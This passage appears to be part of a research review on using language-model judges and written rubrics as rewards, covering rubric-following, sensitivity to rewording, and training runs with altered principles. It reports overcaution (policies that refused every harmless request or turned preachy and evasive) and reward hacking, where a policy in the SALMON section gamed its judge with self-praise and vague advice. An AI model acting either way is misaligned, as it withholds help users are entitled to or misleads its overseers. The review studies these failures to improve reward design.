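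The best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, got every criterion right for 32.78% of open-ended prompts and 53.17% of reasoning prompts. Its accuracy on single criteria was higher, at about 70% and 81%, but one error was enough to make a whole prompt count as wrong. Prompts had between three and four criteria on average, so independent errors at those rates would leave about 30% and 49% of prompts completely correct, slightly less than o4-mini achieved. The researchers had also discarded pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality, which made the remaining pairs harder to judge.

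Other judges did fail to switch between criteria. UnifiedReward, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for judging, was right about 55% of the time on single criteria in open-ended tasks. If its errors had been independent, it would have got both sides of a conflict right about 30% of the time, but it did so only 8.4% of the time. In more than four-fifths of the prompts with conflicts, it picked the same response under all the conflicting criteria. The general model it was built from made that mistake less often. Xiong and colleagues blame training on a single overall preference, which teaches a judge to pick the better response overall, whichever criterion it is given. A specialised judge can therefore be a worse choice than a general one for a team that expects to edit its criteria.

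Putting all the criteria into one prompt adds further problems. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which others it scores at the same time, even when the response stays the same. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a criterion's position in the list had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Adding a line about tone to a rubric could therefore change the scores for accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used a separate call for each criterion by default, partly to prevent such spillover, but this multiplies the number of judge calls in training.

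### Combining criteria into one verdict

Most judge prompts ask for a single score or winner, so the judge has to weigh the criteria against each other. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges to compare responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. The prompt gave no weights for these criteria. Across four judges, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the style score, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness.

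A judge may choose a response first and then give it a high style score, so a correlation doesn't show that style caused the verdict. The researchers therefore also altered one model's responses and measured how far that model's overall score fell.

| Change to every response | Fall in overall score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text made as short as possible | 63% |
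| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence, while a factual error may affect only one, but most developers would still want a major error to lower the score by more than 13%. Scores also fell for short text, even though conciseness was one of the listed criteria. Compression may have removed useful content, but listing "conciseness" did not make the judge favour brief answers overall. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) cite these findings and those of Hu and colleagues as reasons to doubt that judges follow the instructions in their prompts.

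*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges follow an explicit rule for combining criteria. In the simplest version of its benchmark, TradeoffBench, the judge receives a list showing which of two responses did better on each of five criteria, so it doesn't have to evaluate any text. A response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on something, the judge must answer that the winner is undetermined. The prompt tells the judge not to use weights, priorities or majority votes.

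Six open-weight judges with reasoning switched off, or without a reasoning mode, correctly decided all 2,855 cases without a conflict. In the 1,345 cases with a conflict, they broke the rule and named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, the judges stayed with the same response in 577 choices. All 577 went to the response that was better on more criteria, which is the majority vote that the prompt had forbidden.

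Switching on reasoning almost eliminated violations of the rule, with three open-weight models breaking it only twice in 9,720 judgements. This is the clearest sign that newer judges can follow an explicit change to the rule, including one that goes against how they usually judge.

The improvement was much smaller when judges had to read actual responses. Pan and colleagues gave four reasoning judges the same kind of rule, along with responses for which human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 cases, and one open-weight judge did so in 25 of 29. The samples are small, but the contrast with the previous test suggests that the judges could apply the rule and that the difficulty was in scoring the responses. Their scores on the individual criteria differed from the raters' scores, so they often showed no conflict where the raters'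 scores did.

When a rubric doesn't say how to resolve conflicts between its criteria, the judge has to supply a rule. In 29.8% of 400 such cases, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without stating the trade-off it had assumed. In reinforcement learning, that assumption becomes part of the objective without appearing in the judge prompt.

### Which edits judges are likely to follow

Editing a rubric can have large effects, but getting the intended effect is difficult. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared changing the rubric with changing the judge on the same outputs and found that the rubric mattered more.

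Judges follow an edit most reliably when it names a concrete feature that is easy to see in the response and that they don't already penalise. They do worse when they have to infer the criterion from a description of the users. Longer definitions of familiar words seem to have little effect, although the evidence comes from old models. Judges are least reliable when an edit requires a small or specialised judge to reward something it normally penalises.

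The effect of changing the criteria's priorities depends on whether the judge or a program combines the scores. Feuer and colleagues found that a judge that returns one overall score may weight the criteria in its own way. Explicit rubric scoring, which Gunjal and colleagues used, avoids this because a program applies the weights. The judge's answers on single criteria can still be wrong, but the developer can inspect them one at a time.

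Research on how to write these edits is at an early stage. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites a study of essay scoring and instruction following in which representative examples, added context and separate calls for each criterion tended to bring judges closer to human raters, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further away. Examples don't always help. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score summaries, adding one worked example to the prompt lowered the average correlation with human scores from 0.52 to 0.37, and adding five instead lowered it to 0.49. *Agreement Without Alignment* itself found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people, so agreement among judges can't confirm that an edit worked. A team's human-labelled test set should include pairs for which the old and new criteria favour different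 responses, because a judge that ignored the edit could get every other pair right.

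## Tests of whether rewording alone changes verdicts

Editing a judge prompt to change its criteria also changes its wording, and the new wording may itself change verdicts. If, for example, a team adds a line about brevity and 20% of verdicts change, some of those changes may come from the new criterion and others from the different wording. Benchmarks such as RABench can't separate the two effects, because every change of principle is also a change of wording. Other researchers have therefore kept the criterion fixed and changed only the words.

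Unintended changes in verdicts caused by rewording matter a lot in training because they last as long as the prompt does, so the policy can learn from them. A judge's random errors partly cancel out over the thousands of calls in a run.

### Two wordings of the same request

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges from eight developers, run on six providers' services. The benchmark has 880 items from existing human-labelled datasets. Each item comes with two wordings of the instruction, while the text being judged stays identical. For example, one pair is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both answered yes or no.

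The basic score is the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict under both wordings. But judges sometimes change their verdicts when they receive exactly the same prompt twice, so the researchers also sent each wording a second time. Their main measure subtracts one kind of agreement from the other:

ΔJSS = (agreement across wordings) − (agreement on repeats of the same wording)

A negative difference in Judge Sensitivity Score (ΔJSS) means that rewording the prompt changes more verdicts than repeating it does. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same rating to 79.2% of summaries when the prompt was reworded and 99.8% when it was repeated, a ΔJSS of −0.206.

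| Task | Verdict | Judges with usable results | Average agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 |
| Whether a statement is factually correct | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 |
| Which response people preferred | A or B | 20 | 0.045 |
| Which passage is more relevant to a query | A or B | 24 | 0.034 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treated a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. Because models from one developer tend to share weaknesses, they did not count seven models from one company as seven independent pieces of evidence. After this adjustment, the losses on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 0.02. The other two losses may also be above 0.02, but the evidence was too weak to establish it.

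Coherence did so much worse largely because its five-point scale gives a verdict more ways to change. When the researchers merged ratings of 1 to 3 into "low" and 4 to 5 into "high", the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. Most of the changed ratings had moved by a single point. A yes-or-no format can also hide a real change, because a judge that goes from a confident "yes" to a hesitant one still counts as consistent.

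Zhang and colleagues found that judge prompts asking for ratings produce fewer ties than those asking for true-or-false verdicts, which gives training more differences in reward to learn from. But the prompt's wording can also affect the reward more when the scale is finer.

GRPO can magnify one-point changes in ratings. If four responses in a group all score 4 out of 5, the policy gets no training signal from them. If a rewording raises one rating to 5, that response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so this small difference produces advantages as large as a bigger one would.

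The size of the loss depends heavily on the judge. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.298, which suggests newer models may be improving, but Llama 4 Scout is also fairly recent and lost 0.330. Model size did not reliably predict stability either. Among three Qwen3 models, the largest was no more stable than the middle one on factual accuracy and less stable on relevance. The study included no OpenAI models and few of the largest models from other developers, so it provides little evidence about the most expensive judges.

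### Why an unstable judge can look insensitive

The subtraction is necessary, but it has a serious weakness. Suppose a judge gives verdict k with probability p_k under the first wording and q_k under the second. For one item, the expected agreement on repeats, averaged over the two wordings, is ½(Σp_k² + Σq_k²). The expected agreement across wordings is Σp_k·q_k. Subtracting the first from the second gives

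expected ΔJSS = −½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

A judge that always answers "yes" under one wording and always "no" under the other scores −1. A noisier judge might answer "yes" 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other. Its verdicts agree 48% of the time across wordings and 52% of the time across repeats of the same wording, so it scores 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04. The rewording reverses the majority verdict of both judges, but the second judge's score makes it look almost unaffected.

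A policy could still learn from the noisy judge's change. If "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0, the response's average reward has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4.

One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its own coherence rating just 63% of the time, so it had little agreement left to lose when the prompt was reworded. Its loss of only 0.002 would otherwise make it one of the most stable judges in the study. Bellibatlu and colleagues did not interpret any result where agreement on repeats was below 0.90, which removed 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task.

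They also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, software that sent it items in batches of fifty and did not let the researchers control how randomly it sampled. The judge became much less reliable, as agreement across wordings on coherence fell from 0.792 to 0.560 and agreement on repeats fell further, from 0.998 to 0.684. The measured effect of rewording is the difference between these two figures, so it shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. A team should test a judge prompt with the software and decoding settings it will use in training, and check agreement on repeats before interpreting the difference.

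### What went wrong in the first version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after review. Its 75 items were written into the program's source code, although the paper described them as coming from benchmarks. That version also had two other defects that are easy to repeat when testing an edited prompt.

The earlier version of the test put the correct candidate first in every comparison, so a judge that always answered "A" looked both accurate and perfectly consistent. The new version shows each pair in both orders, so this judge would get only half the comparisons right.

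One wording of the factual-accuracy question asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant the response was accurate, while in the other wordings "yes" did. The test therefore counted a judge as having changed its verdict even when it answered both versions correctly. The rate of changed verdicts was nearly the same for every judge, which pointed to a fault in the test rather than in the models. A developer who changes "Is the answer accurate?" to "Does the answer contain errors?" also has to change the parser, or the edit will reverse the reward.

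The first version tested only three judges, all from one developer, and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. The larger study did not support this claim, and the researchers withdrew it.

The rebuilt benchmark still assumes that its paired wordings mean the same thing. Automated checks confirmed that both wordings in a pair use the same set of answers in the same direction, but no person or independent model rated the 40 pairs for equivalence. The assumption seems reasonable because the wordings are short and look interchangeable, but it would be harder to defend for a page-long rubric.

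### Whether the scoring method is to blame

Hua and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artefact of how researchers score answers. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the objection concerns two common methods, taking the answer to which the model gives the highest probability and accepting only answers that match a fixed format. If a new wording leads the model to give the right answer in a slightly different form, it might be marked wrong. Hua and colleagues found that results varied less across prompts when a language model judged the answers instead.

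Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this comparison is between ways of scoring a model, while theirs tests the scorer. Even if a judge makes a benchmark less sensitive to wording, someone still needs to measure how sensitive the judge is. They also say lenient answer matching can't inflate their results, because their judges choose from a small, fixed set of answers and the parser is strict.

The first part of the reply is convincing, but the second is incomplete. Hua and colleagues criticise strict parsers, among other things, and JudgeSense counts an answer it can't parse as a disagreement. This clearly affected one result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the relevance of medical passages, 32.7% of its answers couldn't be parsed under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other, so the researchers left that result out of their interpretation.

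However, the objection does not explain the main finding. Rewording had its largest effect on coherence, where fewer than 1% of each judge's answers were unreadable, so the judges did return different numbers.

The distinction between the judge and the parser matters less for training than for research because the parser is part of the reward definition. A prompt wording that makes the judge's answers harder to parse changes the reward even if the underlying judgment stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused to answer about a quarter of the relevance prompts. A team has to decide what reward a response gets when the judge refuses or its answer can't be parsed, and should count both outcomes for each version of the prompt.

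### Close comparisons and small changes in score

Rewording is most likely to change a verdict when two responses are about equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested this situation with pairs of strong responses, which received average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On each of ten questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the responses 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question (25%).

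With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 11% to 47%, and the true uncertainty is greater because both judges saw the same ten questions. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed the procedure as well as the wording.

Random variation probably explains some of the changes, but not all. When the judges compared the same responses 50 times under the same prompt, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. Majorities are steadier than single verdicts, and in Yagubyan's simulation, a majority of 20 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 97% of the time. By that estimate, random variation alone would have changed the majority in about one of the 20 cases.

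Because the test used closely matched responses, 25% is a poor estimate for judging in general. It may be more relevant to GRPO, where all the responses in a group come from the same policy and many will be similar in quality.

Averages can hide changes in individual scores. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a system that picks a jury of language models for each text and weights each model's score by its likely reliability. In one check, they removed the list of valid scores from the judges' prompt, and about 30% of scores moved by one point. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, whether the score matched the human one didn't change in 439 of 495 cases (88.7%). The jury also changed little, keeping an average of 3.5 of its four members. Li and colleagues conclude that their system is highly robust to changes in the prompt.

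That conclusion is fair for a system that reports combined scores but would be too optimistic for training. The 439 cases include those where the judge disagreed with the human under both prompts, and in those it could have given two different wrong scores. Also, when reinforcement learning uses a single judge, no jury smooths out its scores. On the other hand, the researchers did not rerun the original prompt, so some of the 30% may be ordinary noise. Deleting the list of valid scores also removes information, so it is not a pure rewording.

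Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, offer a way to find the verdicts most at risk. Their method estimates how reliable a panel's decision is on each item without needing the right answer. It models the log-odds that judge j prefers the first response to item i under condition c:

log-odds = a_j·q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise

Here q_i is the panel's underlying preference on the item, a_j is how strongly the judge responds to that preference, and b_j is the judge's general leaning. A condition, such as a different answer order or a different rubric, shifts all the judges by δ_c and shifts judge j by a further κ_jc.

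The model explains why close verdicts are easily reversed. If a new condition adds 0.5 to the log-odds, a judge that was evenly split moves from 50% to 62%, while one that was 95% sure moves only to 97%. The same prompt change can reverse many close verdicts and leave the obvious ones unchanged, so testing only on clear-cut examples would miss most of the effect.

Ba and colleagues combine this sensitivity with two measures of uncertainty to give each item a risk score. On data from Chatbot Arena, the panel's majority was wrong for 34.3% of all items, but for only 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. In one case all the judges agreed on the wrong response, and the method flagged the item because the preference was very sensitive to the order of the answers. Agreement among judges under one version of a prompt therefore doesn't show that they would reach the same verdict under another.

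The study is less direct evidence about wording because only the order of the answers varied in the Chatbot Arena data. The rubric also varied in two smaller datasets, but one alternative rubric required judges to reject any response with a material error, which changes the criterion and not only its wording. The method would still suit a team that wanted to send its most fragile verdicts to human reviewers.

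### Wording in longer rubrics

A rubric has many more words than a one-line question, so more wording could affect the result. Bagaria and colleagues found that reversing medical criteria often left a small judge's verdict unchanged. They also trained a classifier to predict the judge's yes-or-no verdicts from the criterion's text alone, without the conversation or the response. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

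Criteria containing words such as "fail" and "should" received negative verdicts more often, but this doesn't prove that the wording caused the verdicts. Those criteria may have described more demanding requirements. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and a person who knew the subject could predict which ones most responses would fail.

The reversed criteria provide better evidence that the judge had a fixed leaning toward "not met". It marked both a criterion and its opposite "not met" in 82.4% of cases for responses from Google's Gemma model and 64.7% for Llama's. A response can fail both versions if it never mentions the subject, but that seems unlikely to explain so many cases. A judge with this leaning would look very stable under rewording even though the criterion had little effect on its verdicts, which is another reason to test stability and criterion following together.

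One way to limit the effect of wording is to have the judge work from a fixed checklist. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system that does this with an off-the-shelf judge. A language model first turns the written rubric into a 20-item checklist. The system then locks the checklist and records a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. For each response, the judge marks every item as absent, partly present or clearly present and quotes supporting evidence. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts these marks into a final score.

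Hong and colleagues tested the system with an original rubric, the same rubric in reverse order, and a paraphrase. The system's agreement with human scores stayed relatively stable, while methods that gave the judge the raw rubric tended to vary more. This difference was smaller when the rubric was short and simple. Removing the locked checklist lowered agreement with humans on all four datasets by 0.02 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, though some of these differences were within the margin of error.

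Locking stops the judge from reinterpreting the rubric for each response, but an edited rubric needs a new checklist, and the model that writes the checklist may produce a different one each time. The final conversion would also need new human scores, because the old ones reflect the old criteria. Verdicts can change even when overall agreement with humans doesn't, since two versions of a rubric can be equally accurate overall but lead to wrong verdicts on different responses.

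### Separating an edit from its wording

A team can extend the JudgeSense design to test an edit. It runs the old prompt twice on a fixed set of response pairs, then runs a reworded version of the old prompt and the edited prompt on the same pairs. For each later run, it counts how many verdicts differ from the first run.

The human-labelled test set needs both pairs where the old and new criteria favour the same response and pairs where they favour different ones. The table gives made-up results for 100 pairs of each kind.

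| Second run | Verdicts changed when both criteria favour the same response | Verdicts changed when the criteria favour different responses |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, repeated | 3% | 4% |
| Old prompt, reworded | 9% | 12% |
| Edited prompt | 14% | 70% |

In the middle column, no verdict should change if the judge was right to begin with. Repetition changes 3% of verdicts and rewording changes 9%, so the wording accounts for about six points. The edited prompt changes 14%, which suggests about five points of spillover from the new criterion. In the last column, nearly every verdict should change. The edited prompt changes 70%, compared with 12% for rewording, so the new criterion clearly has an effect, but the judge still fails to switch in many cases.

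These subtractions are only approximate, because a pair that changes under the rewording might also have changed under the edit. Small gaps can be due to chance. With 100 pairs, a rate of 9% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so confirming the five-point spillover in the example would require a larger test.

If the repeat rate is high, the team should reduce the noise before interpreting the other two rates. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, helps but doesn't remove the noise. In Yagubyan's tests, setting it to zero cut GPT-4o-mini's rate of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Taking the majority of several verdicts also helps, but the result then describes the majority verdict and would not predict what happens in training if the reward came from a single call.

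For a judge that gives ratings, the team should compare how it ranks responses to the same prompt under each wording, because a shift that affects the whole group equally has no effect in GRPO. The team should also try more than one rewording, since a single paraphrase might change the verdicts much more or much less than most would.

The team also needs to test a paraphrase of the edited prompt, because even a synonym can change the objective. It can then read the pairs that get different verdicts under the two wordings and choose the wording whose verdicts it wants to reward.

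## Training experiments in which the principles were changed

When a judge follows an edit to its prompt, the reward changes, but developers make the edit to change the trained model. The most direct test of whether the model changes is to train two policies from the same starting weights, on the same prompts and with the same judge, changing only the criterion between them. Any difference between the two policies comes from the edit or from chance. Repeating both runs with other random seeds shows how large the chance differences are.

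Few researchers have trained policies under different principles and compared the results. Most train one policy under one text and compare it with the starting model or with a policy trained on human labels. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for example, the majority of human annotators preferred the policy trained on a written reward in 50.7% of comparisons and the original model in 8.7%. This is good evidence that a written reward can work, but it doesn't show how a different text would have changed the result.

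### Making a preachy model less preachy

The earliest example, from 2022, is informal. Bai and colleagues found that too much training made their policy overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests. It also picked up stock phrases, telling many of them "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage this behaviour. One published principle is to choose the less harmful response but avoid any that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive".

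Three of the 16 principles used to label responses contain wording like this. The AI labeller received one principle at random for each comparison, so if all 16 were equally likely, the softer wording applied to about 19% of the labels.

The wording of the principles affected the policy indirectly. The AI labeller compared pairs of responses to 182,831 prompts, and the researchers mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They trained a preference model (their name for a reward model) on the mixture, then used that model to train the policy. Changing a principle therefore required new AI labels and a new preference model.

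The only evidence that the rewrite worked is a before-and-after comparison, reported without numbers, in which it "seemed to improve behavior qualitatively". The researchers also made other changes that they thought helped. They drew on 16 principles instead of one, and when the labeller reasoned before answering, they limited its confidence to between 40% and 60%, because the policy otherwise learned to give more extreme responses. It is therefore unclear how much the new wording contributed. Since the researchers blamed the problem on overtraining, a shorter run might have helped too.

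The same paper describes a model trained on human labels that no longer matched what the researchers wanted. In the team's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, and the model trained on their labels often refused to discuss sensitive subjects. For the 2022 study, the researchers told the crowdworkers who compared finished models to prefer answers that engaged with the request. This lowered the human-feedback model's score but didn't change its behaviour, because the model was still trained on the old labels.

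In 2023, Anthropic tested a much larger change to the text. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* describes training with a list of written principles and then with just one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models also became harmless assistants with the single principle. This is closer to a comparison of two texts than most early work. It also suggests that deleting one specific principle may not change much if a large model already associates a general principle with many specific behaviours.

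The 2022 procedure is no longer current. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that it uses its constitution at various stages of training, so an edit to that document could affect a model through several of those stages.

### Adding principles without retraining the reward model

Sun and colleagues removed the relabelling step in 2023 with SALMON, a method built around an instructable reward model. It works as follows:

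1. The starting policy writes two responses to a prompt. The same model then compares them under each principle separately. A principle's score is the log-probability of choosing response A minus that of choosing response B, averaged over both orders of presentation.
2. The researchers write a negative version of every principle. The positive version of "Concise" asks for the necessary information in few words, and the negative version asks for a response that avoids dealing with the task directly.
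3. For each training example, they draw several principles at random and swap some for their negative versions. The principle with the largest score difference decides which response gets the "better" label.
4. The reward model learns to predict that label from the prompt, the responses and the list of principles.
5. During policy training, the reward model receives three principles drawn at random for each prompt. The researchers raised the odds of drawing a principle about consistent reasoning for reasoning problems and one about ethics for prompts that invite harmful answers.

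Suppose conciseness favours response A by 2 points and honesty favours B by 0.5. If both principles appear in their positive form, A gets the preference label, but if conciseness appears in its negative form, B gets it. The reward model learns to follow the principle with the largest score gap rather than to weigh the principles against each other. The negative forms also aren't always true opposites, since evasiveness is not the opposite of brevity.

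Drawing three principles per prompt also reduces the effect of editing one. If a list had 12 principles, all equally likely to be drawn, each would apply to a quarter of the prompts, so rewriting one would leave the reward unchanged on the rest.

In early runs, the policy learned three ways to get high scores without giving better answers. It offered vague, high-level advice instead of a solution, praised its own response, and kept teaching after it had answered, for instance by adding similar examples to a solved mathematics problem. Sun and colleagues wrote one new principle against each behavior and gave these to the same reward model, without collecting new labels. They call the additions "markedly effective" but do not report how often the policy showed each behavior before and after the change.

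One experiment tested the reward model on comparisons from an existing helpfulness test, with an added sentence of self-praise designed to fool it. With general principles about helpfulness, the reward model picked the right response only 17.3% of the time. With the new principles, including one telling the AI not to comment on its own response, it did so 89.8% of the time. Accuracy on the ordinary version of the test fell slightly, from 72.1% to 69.8%.

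This test compares results before and after an edit, and the effect is very large, but it measures the scorer, not the policy. Until someone noticed the self-praise trick and wrote a principle against it, the instructable model was much easier to fool than a conventional reward model from the same project, which scored 56.3% on the self-praise test.

The finished assistant, Dromedary-2, scored 7.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4, up from 6.91 before reinforcement learning. This shows the whole method can work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the three added principles. The training also included bonuses for length and for answering in several languages.

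### Three policies from three sets of principles

An appendix to the SALMON paper comes much closer to the direct test. Sun and colleagues trained separate copies of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 20 to 50 steps, using principles about helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. They then gave each model multiple-choice questions about which of two responses was better. The table shows the share each model answered correctly.

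| Questions about | Before training | Helpful principles | Harmless principles | Honest principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Harmlessness | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Honesty | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Each set of principles produced the best or tied-best score on its own kind of question. As expected, switching from helpful to harmless principles raised the harmlessness score by five points and lowered the helpfulness score by six.

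The differences are small, though. Bai and colleagues describe this question set as having 221 comparisons, about 55 per category, so each question is worth nearly two points and the gaps of five and six points amount to about three questions each. The paper gives one figure per model and no margin of error. The largest change was an unintended fall of 11 points in the "other" category under both the helpful and the harmless principles. Multiple-choice questions also measure which answer a model prefers, which may differ from what it writes.

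Sun and colleagues also tried to reduce false refusals, where a model declines a harmless request. They removed the safety principles and trained Llama 2's chat model for another 100 steps. They say in the introduction that tailored principles were effective at this, but they tested the model on MT-Bench, which measures general chat quality, and the score rose from 6.88 to 6.95. They report no refusal rate, so the claim about refusals has no direct support.

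### Rules with fitted weights

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards (Mu et al., 2024) replaces broad principles with small yes-or-no statements called propositions, such as that the response contains a short apology or that it uses judgmental language about the user's request. For each type of request, a set of rules ranks combinations of these propositions. When the model should refuse outright, a refusal with a brief apology ranks highest, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer that provides the forbidden content ranks lowest.

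A grader, which is a language model with a prompt for each proposition, estimates the probability φ that the proposition is true. The method adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness:

R_total = R_model + Σ w_i · φ_i

To find the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them with the rules. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimises

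loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss reaches zero once the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. The researchers used the 518 responses they labelled by hand to tune the grader's prompts.

Larger graders were much more accurate. On those labelled responses, four models of increasing size judged the propositions correctly 43.8%, 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6% of the time. The smallest model scored lower than guessing would on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, which is about half right. Mu and colleagues also trained policies with graders of different sizes. Safety stayed about the same, but smaller graders produced policies that refused more harmless requests. A weak judge can therefore bias a policy in a particular direction, which is worse than adding noise.

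The main experiment compared three large policies, and researchers familiar with the guidelines judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training signal | Responses without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human labels for helpfulness and safety | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
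| Helpfulness labels plus written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a policy has to do well on both to score highly. The policy trained with the rules scored 97.1%, clearly higher than the 91.7% of the policy trained on human safety labels. It led the helpfulness-only policy by 1.3 points, which is about the size of the uncertainty. The policy trained on human safety labels was still the safest of the three, so a developer who cared more about preventing forbidden content than about avoiding unnecessary refusals might prefer it.

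This result shows that a written reward can work, but it doesn't compare old rules with new ones. The paper's account of how the human-label policy went wrong is better evidence of how much work corrections take. The first version of that policy refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the relevant training examples included a refusal marked as a bad response, so the reward model had learned that refusals were nearly as good as helpful answers. The researchers replaced responses in the data by hand with refusals from a list of about 50, then trained again. A grader using written rules would have penalised each unnecessary refusal as soon as the policy produced it.

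The researchers also added the rules to two reward models that caused too many refusals. With the reward model trained on human safety labels, unnecessary refusals fell by 16 percentage points. With the one trained on outdated safety labels, they fell by about 10 points, and safety also improved. Both experiments directly compared policies trained with and without the rules, and the results suggest that a team can repair an old reward model by adding rules to its score, without replacing it.

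### Edits that require new weights

Changing the text alone may not be enough in this system, because the weights depend on everything they were fitted to. Suppose the ordinary reward model gives a polite refusal 0 and a judgmental one 0.2. If the two differ only in the "judgmental" proposition, its weight must be −1.2 or lower for the polite refusal to lead by at least one point. If the team then switches to a reward model that gives the judgmental refusal 2, that refusal scores 0.8 with the old weight and beats the polite one, even though the rules haven't changed. The weight would need to fall to −3 to restore the one-point lead.

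The next table follows from what the fitting procedure takes as input. Mu and colleagues did not test each kind of edit separately.

| Edit | Work needed before training the policy |
|---|---|
| Explain to the grader more clearly what counts as an apology | Retest the grader on labelled responses and check that the total reward still ranks responses correctly |
| Decide that apologies are undesirable | Rank the synthetic responses again and refit the weights |
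| Add a proposition, such as "offers a safe alternative" | Write and test a grader prompt, generate responses that differ on this point, and refit the weights |
| Replace the ordinary reward model | Refit the weights |

Refitting the weights takes little data, since about 300 prompts per type of request gave a low error rate. A side experiment with medium-sized policies suggests that forgetting to refit could have serious consequences. Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand and trained one policy with them and another with the same weights multiplied by ten. With the larger weights, the share of refusals in the ideal style rose from 2.9% to 67.5%, and the share of responses without forbidden content rose from 96.2% to 98.6%, but the share of harmless requests that the policy answered fell from 90.3% to 87.7%. This is a twin-policy test of a changed reward definition, but the change was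 to a number in a program, and the judge prompts were identical.

### One principle against a conventional reward model

More recently, Yu and colleagues used RewardAnything, their instructable reward model, to train Qwen3-8B with a single principle. Under this principle, the policy should, in order of priority, refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and decline gently while suggesting an alternative. The principle was more complex than those used to train RewardAnything and was not among them. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts without preference labels.

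The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with Skywork, a conventional reward model that does well on safety comparisons, using the same prompts and GRPO settings. They report that the policy trained with the principle refused slightly fewer safe requests than the Skywork policy or the original model. It still refused most unsafe requests, but more of its refusals were warm and offered alternatives. GPT-4.1 also preferred its writing.

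The gentler refusals are the most persuasive result, because they match an unusual instruction in the principle and a general reward model would probably not score them higher. But Yu and colleagues trained the two policies with different reward models, so some of the difference may come from RewardAnything being a better scorer in general (it also beat Skywork on benchmarks). They did not train a policy under a second version of the principle. Training one with the same reward model and an instruction to refuse bluntly would have shown how much the text itself contributed.

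### Matched training runs in 2026

The most useful recent comparison of judge prompts is by Zhang and colleagues, who trained small policies with the same criteria but different judging instructions. They used two policies (1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters), two judges, and four tests in medicine and science, which gives 16 comparisons for each instruction. A larger model not used in training graded the results.

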